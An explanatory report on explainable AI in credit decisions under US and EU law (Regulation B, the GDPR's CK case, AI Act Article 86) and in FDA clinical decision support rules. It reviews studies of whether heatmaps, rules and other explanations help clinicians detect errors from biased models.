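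Testing tools on the same models makes the comparison fairer, because a company that tests only its own tool on its own model can't show whether a competitor's would have done better. But models built for a study may have fewer correlated features than a lender's production model, and the loan tree shows how much correlated features matter. A lender would need to repeat both evaluations on its own model.

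Agreement between tools is only indirect evidence that the reasons are correct. Two tools can agree because they use the same comparison group. Tools can also rank the reasons identically and still produce different notices. For example, if a lender prints only contributions above 0.1, the long-employed applicant's notice lists only arrears under the first method in the table, but both arrears and income under the third.

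The loan tree also shows why faithfulness is hard to test. One test improves all the listed factors at once and checks whether the model now approves. The list "arrears, income" passes even though income was irrelevant, because clearing the arrears is enough. Changing one factor at a time would reveal that error, but this method fails for an applicant with a low income, a short time in the job and arrears. No single change gets her approved, so the test would wrongly reject every reason on her list. A sound test has to search for the smallest combinations of changes that reverse the decision.

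Zest AI's *Model explainability reexplained* (2025) argues that inferior explanation methods can produce inaccurate notices and undermine a lender's legal compliance. It distinguishes the company's own method from "post hoc" ones and reports an experiment that, according to the company, confirms the method's accuracy. The differences in the table above justify the warning. The experiment is weaker support for the product, because Zest AI ran it and sells the software.

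US federal guidance has been inconsistent. In January 2025, a special edition of the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* discussed how lenders derive reasons from machine-learning models, and a commentary on LexBlog called it the agency's clearest directives on the subject. Four months later, the CFPB withdrew the two circulars. State regulators have meanwhile become more active. According to Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026), the Conference of State Bank Supervisors has released a framework for state examiners who review AI, and Colorado has published draft rules on automated decisions. It therefore makes sense for a national lender to keep records of how it derives and tests its reasons for refusing credit, even if federal examiners don't ask for them.

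### The right to an explanation in the EU

In the leading European Union case, an Austrian phone company refused a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, a mobile-phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The firm told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data, and gave her a score that indicated her credit standing was very good.

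The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made solely by automated means. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK this information, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK sued again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court recommended disclosing her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose other people's scores for the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

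In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 27, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union recognized a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and the company must explain even a complicated system.

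The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation, much like the US rule on factors actually scored. CK, for example, received an account that was easy to follow but didn't match the decision. A rule list that agrees with a lender's random forest on 94% of applicants would create a similar risk for the other 6%, because its reasons would be for a decision the forest didn't make.

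The judgment also suggests what a good explanation might contain, since a national court could find it sufficient to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The applicant with ten years in her job could be told that the lender would have approved the loan without the arrears, but would still have refused it if she had the same arrears and a higher income. This is a contrastive explanation with an extra fact about income, which corrects the impression given by the reason codes. A list of Shapley values doesn't contain the same information, because a contribution of 0.067 doesn't show whether raising her income would change the outcome.

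The suggestion leaves room for other forms of explanation. But the American commentary and the European judgment point to different calculations, so a lender that operates in both the US and the EU can't assume that reason codes comparing an applicant with an average will satisfy a European court.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company must give information it considers secret to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. It rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data. An applicant may therefore never see the evidence needed to check her explanation, but an authority with access to the model could run the tests for her.

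### Article 86 and when it applies

The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including assessing a person's creditworthiness. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organization, argues that these explanations must be good enough for consumers to challenge a decision.

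Article 86 covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, so it can apply when a loan officer makes the final decision after reading a score. The GDPR right discussed in CK's case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. But Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the right.

For consumer loans, that other law may soon cover most cases. Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive, in the text on Lawplayer, applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person also took part. Consumers can then request human intervention, including a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic. Member states must apply their national versions from November 20, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023).

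The start date of Article 86 is less clear. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The original dates were August 2, 2026 and August 2, 2027, respectively.

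But White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the extension as covering most of the obligations in Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On a strict reading, the right to an explanation could already apply. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in Chapter III, so the right arguably has little effect until those rules apply. A lender that plans to wait until December 2027 should get legal advice first. In either case, the GDPR already requires it to explain refusals made solely by automated means.

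### Transformers that read bank transactions

Boosted trees use features that staff have defined, such as income or the number of missed payments, so each contribution to a credit score can be traced to a named feature. Some lenders now use transformers that take a customer's transactions directly as input. Nubank, a large digital bank based in Brazil, said in 2025 that it had begun using nuFormer, its transformer-based model of customers' financial behaviour, to help set credit-card limits.

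A model of this kind makes it much harder to give specific reasons. A year of card payments may contain a thousand transactions, each with an amount, a date and a merchant. Attention weights have no sign, so a heatmap of them could not show that an overdraft fee raised the applicant's risk while a salary payment lowered it.

A lender can also use the transformer to summarize the transactions as a few hundred numbers, add these to the ordinary features, and train boosted trees on the result. TreeSHAP can then calculate exactly how much each feature contributed to the trees' output, but the largest contribution to a refusal may come from component 17 of the summary, which is useless as a reason on a notice. Adding up the contributions of all the components gives a reason such as "transaction history", which is too broad to tell the applicant whether the problem was rent, gambling or something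 else.

A more promising approach is to sort the transactions into groups that an applicant would recognize. With five groups, such as salary, rent, overdraft fees, gambling and cash withdrawals, there are only 32 ways to choose which groups to keep and which to replace. Running the whole model on each combination gives an exact Shapley value for every group. Like other model-agnostic methods, this one can produce unrealistic inputs. Removing the salary payments, for example, makes the applicant look like someone who has lost her job. Replacing the applicant's salary with another customer's avoids this, but the lender then has to choose a comparison group.

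In Circular 2023-03, since withdrawn, the CFPB warned that "purchasing history" would probably be too vague as a reason, and that the lender should identify the behaviour that counted against the customer. Regulation B still requires specific reasons, but it doesn't define how specific they must be when the model uses data on every purchase.

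## Whether clinicians can check a recommendation by its explanation

US law also gives explanations a role in medicine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that supports diagnosis or treatment. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some of this software, on condition that health professionals can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The condition works only if people who see an explanation can tell a bad recommendation from a good one, which several experiments have tested.

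### The four criteria

Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act:

1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as practice guidelines.
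3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis of the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but it remains a device under FDA oversight. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. This guidance is not binding, so a developer can satisfy the law in another way.

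The FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026 and reissued it on January 29. The FDA reads criterion 3 as covering software that gives doctors options to consider, so software that gives a specific diagnosis or instruction fails it. However, the agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. At a town hall on March 11, an FDA official applied this policy to software that outputs a single risk score (*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, transcript, 2026).

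The other change is that the FDA now considers urgent decisions only under criterion 4. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the January 6 text still mentioned them under criterion 3 in at least one place. The reissued version removed that wording. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions. A doctor with no time to consider other information is more likely to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the software did not flag it.

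To meet criterion 4, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the inputs it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and on which data. For each patient, the software should show relevant information and flag missing or unexpected values. The FDA adds that doctors benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to their patient.

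### How a rule, an attention map and a scan would fare

The guidance gives no example of a decision tree or an attention map, so a developer has to work out their status from the criteria.

A short decision tree has the best chance of exemption. The COVID-19 tree from Wuhan uses three single laboratory results, which the FDA generally treats as medical information, so it would probably pass criteria 1 and 2. It gives only one prediction, death or survival, so it would need the new enforcement policy on criterion 3. Whether it met criterion 4 would depend on how urgently doctors had to act. The guidance applies the policy to software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, but not to software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care.

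The FDA recommends that the developer provide instructions for obtaining the inputs and a description of the patients in the training data. The Wuhan tree's four rules included neither, so printing them alone would not meet the recommendations.

Rules extracted from a random forest may not be the basis of the forest's recommendation for a patient, even when the rules give the same recommendation.

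An attention map could accompany a transformer that reads discharge summaries and suggests possible diagnoses. The FDA counts discharge summaries as medical information, so the main obstacle would again be criterion 4. The guidance describes software that reads a patient's record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and documented its purpose and intended users. The FDA still considers it a device because doctors cannot tell what information it considered, whether its validation data were independent of its development data, or which key variables influenced its recommendations.

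A word's large weight in an attention map is weak evidence that the word influenced the prediction, and it doesn't show in which direction. The FDA's recommendations for criterion 4 do not include a test of faithfulness, so a developer might present the highlighted words as key variables without running a removal test. At the town hall, an official said that software based on a large language model may meet criterion 4 if it sufficiently enables independent review, but did not specify a method of explanation.

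Software that analyses images fails criterion 1, however good its explanation is. The transformers that classified breast MRI scans and detected pneumothorax would therefore be devices if a company sold them for diagnosis. But software that works from a radiologist's written findings can avoid regulation as a device unless it also takes measurements from the image.

Most experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors used images. An explanation cannot change the legal status of software that analyzes images, but these experiments still test the assumption behind criterion 4.

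### Clinicians shown biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models. One model, for example, favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 were randomly assigned to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions without them. Each clinician assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The explanations were Grad-CAM heatmaps on chest X-rays, so the study did not test attention weights or decision-tree rules.

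Without any help from a model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

| Model shown | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | -11.3 | -9.1 |

The heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from -2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit is possible, but even 7.2 points would not have offset the 11.3-point loss.

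A heatmap is a poor way to reveal this kind of bias because it cannot show the word "age". A clinician would have to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant to pneumonia, work out what the model had inferred from it, and disregard the prediction. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, write that explanations allow physicians to detect when a model relies on artifacts. The result from Jabbour and colleagues is a reason not to assume that heatmaps do this. However, their participants answered a survey about written cases, and clinicians who used one model for months might learn to recognize its faults.

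In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour calls for better tools that explain a model's reasons in terms clinicians can understand. That is reasonable, but her study does not show that a better heatmap would be enough.

A smaller experiment also found little benefit from adding a heatmap. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, and amounts to about seven more correct readings out of 875 if every surgeon read every scan. The surgeons worked through the three conditions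 in order, so practice may also have contributed to the gains.

### Why average accuracy can hide missed errors

An explanation can improve average accuracy while making errors harder to catch. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 patients, and a doctor working without it is right 70% of the time. If she follows the model in half of all cases, whether or not it is right, she makes 80 correct diagnoses on average. If a persuasive explanation leads her to follow it in 80% of cases, she makes 86. But among the ten patients the model gets wrong, her correct diagnoses fall from 3.5 to 1.4.

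*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers used only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct. Anything that persuaded participants to follow the advice would have improved their accuracy, so the study cannot show whether explanations help people recognize incorrect advice. The researchers acknowledge that incorrect advice could have different effects and recommend studying it.

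According to the FDA's guidance, some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their software meets criterion 4. At the town hall, an official said the agency had no specific recommendations on what kind of usability testing would show this. A useful test would show doctors a mix of correct and incorrect recommendations, with and without explanations, and count how many of the incorrect ones they rejected.

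### Attention maps that contained no attention weights

Akula and Zhu (*Attention cannot be an Explanation*, 2022) set out to test whether attention helps people understand a model in tasks where attention is faithful. They divided 180 students with no background in computer vision into nine groups of about 20. The model classified photographs of birds. One group saw only its predictions, and each of the others also saw one type of explanation.

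Despite the paper's title, the experiment did not test attention weights, because its model, VGG-16, is a convolutional network without attention layers. The five methods that Akula and Zhu call attention-based were Grad-CAM, its predecessor CAM, LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and SmoothGrad. All five can produce heatmaps without attention weights, and LIME works with any type of model.

After a familiarization period, the students predicted whether the model would classify new images correctly. Akula and Zhu calculated two scores from these predictions. Justified positive trust is the share of the model's correct classifications that a student predicted would be correct, and justified negative trust is the share of its mistakes that the student predicted. If the model misclassifies 20 images and the student predicts failure on five of them, her justified negative trust is 25%.

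Negative trust matters more for catching errors, but Akula and Zhu also measured reliance, which is proportional to the sum of positive and negative trust. A student who always expects the model to succeed scores 100% on positive trust and 0% on negative trust. A student who tosses a coin scores about 50% on each, for the same total. A high reliance score therefore does not prove that a student is good at spotting mistakes.

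The heatmap groups did not differ significantly from the group without explanations on either trust score or on reliance. Two other methods, TCAV and counterfactual visual explanations, scored significantly higher than the heatmaps. TCAV estimates how much a human concept, such as stripes, affects a classification, and counterfactual visual explanations show what change to the image would have changed its classification. In another test, students compared the reliability of three networks that had all classified the same images correctly. The heatmaps again gave no advantage over seeing no explanation, while counterfactual explanations helped the most.

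With about 20 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from heatmaps. Akula and Zhu also give no trust scores or confidence intervals for the main comparison. The results suggest that concepts and counterfactuals are worth testing with doctors but do not support the claim in the title.

Evidence about real attention maps comes mainly from ratings. Professional coders rated snippets chosen by attention, and radiologists rated attention-based maps for pneumothorax, but neither study measured whether the explanations led the raters to reject wrong predictions.

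### Rules that persuade people to follow wrong advice

In an experiment on diabetes care, rules did not help people catch errors, even though a bias can be explicit in a rule when it is at most suggested by a heatmap. For example, a doctor would immediately see the problem if the software displayed "age 80 or over, therefore pneumonia".

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI: A comparison of rule-based and example-based explanations*, studied decision support for people managing their own diabetes. A rule-based explanation named the condition that led to the advice, while an example-based one described a comparable situation. The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. But both kinds seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation.

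Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that this happened because the explanations described a single decision and not the underlying reasoning. Suppose the software advises a lower insulin dose because the user plans to exercise. The rule shows her which fact determined the advice, but she still needs to know whether exercise should outweigh the large meal she is about to eat.

This experiment tested rules, but not with clinicians. A doctor knows more about insulin and might notice a bad rule that a layperson would accept. The FDA exemption would not cover this kind of software, because criterion 3 requires the user to be a health professional. The guidance classifies software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose as a device for this reason and because the decision is urgent.

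The rules in the experiment also explained only one recommendation at a time. A doctor who reads the complete tree can look for bad rules before it is used on patients. This review can still miss problems, since the Wuhan tree's rules looked medically sensible but failed in other hospitals.

### Validation before explanation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods are unlikely to help doctors decide whether to trust a prediction about an individual patient. A heatmap may show that part of a lung influenced the prediction, but the doctor still has to guess which feature there mattered. People tend to assume it was the one they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend thorough validation on data from both the hospital where the model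 was developed and elsewhere, and they warn against requiring explanations for clinical use. Medicine already accepts drugs whose mechanism is only partly understood if trials show that they work.

External validation can reveal problems that a single explanation doesn't show. Borra and colleagues describe a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. Models trained on data from one scanner manufacturer or protocol lost an average of 0.05 in AUC when tested on data from another. A heatmap for one patient could look reasonable despite this loss.

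But validation is often missing too. In *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, Kishore and Navaneethan (2026) reviewed literature published up to December 2025 on large models that developers adapt to many tasks. They found almost no external or prospective validation of such models for retinal images or continuous glucose monitoring, and no randomized evaluation of one in diabetes care. Their search was not exhaustive, so they may have missed studies. Such validation is feasible. They describe an older system, IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease and received FDA authorization in 2018 after a prospective trial.

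Even good validation only measures a model's average accuracy. If a model is 90% accurate in a doctor's own hospital, she still doesn't know whether it is right about the patient in front of her. This is the strongest reason to want an explanation of the individual case, but the experiments give little evidence that heatmaps or rules meet that need.

The case for explanations is stronger for developers and auditors than for clinicians. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues, 2026) lists finding errors, biases and spurious correlations among the purposes of explanations, along with monitoring a model after release. Unlike a doctor at the bedside, developers can examine explanations for hundreds of patients and test what they suspect.

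Suppose heatmaps for a pneumothorax detector often highlight chest tubes. A doctor who sees one such map can only distrust that prediction. A developer who notices the pattern can measure its effect by dividing the test data into patients with and without tubes. The developer might find that the model detects 90 of 100 cases with a tube but only 50 of 100 without one. The overall detection rate of 70% would not show this difference.

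Ghassemi and colleagues' objection concerns decisions about individual patients, so it does not rule out this use. The two positions conflict mainly when a hospital uses explanations in place of validation.

### How rarely clinical papers test their explanations

An explanation that misrepresents the model can mislead developers and doctors, but many clinical papers present explanations without testing them. Ebraheem and colleagues reviewed 30 studies that used explanation methods on models of voice and speech, for conditions such as Parkinson's disease and depression. Most relied on the researchers' own interpretation of the explanations, and none evaluated the explanations with their intended users. One study displayed simple attention weights and another used attention rollout. A single reviewer selected the studies, so the review may be more likely to have missed some.

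Ebraheem and colleagues also cite a review of explanations in cardiology by Salih and colleagues, in which 47% of the studies did not formally evaluate their explanations. So at most 53% tested faithfulness, and the true share is probably lower, because a formal evaluation may only involve asking doctors whether an explanation looks right.

Studies that do involve users are often weak. The review that describes the neurosurgeons rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who gave Grad-CAM explanations high ratings for understandability and trust. Those ratings show that the clinicians liked the explanations, but they could also have given high ratings to heatmaps from a biased model.
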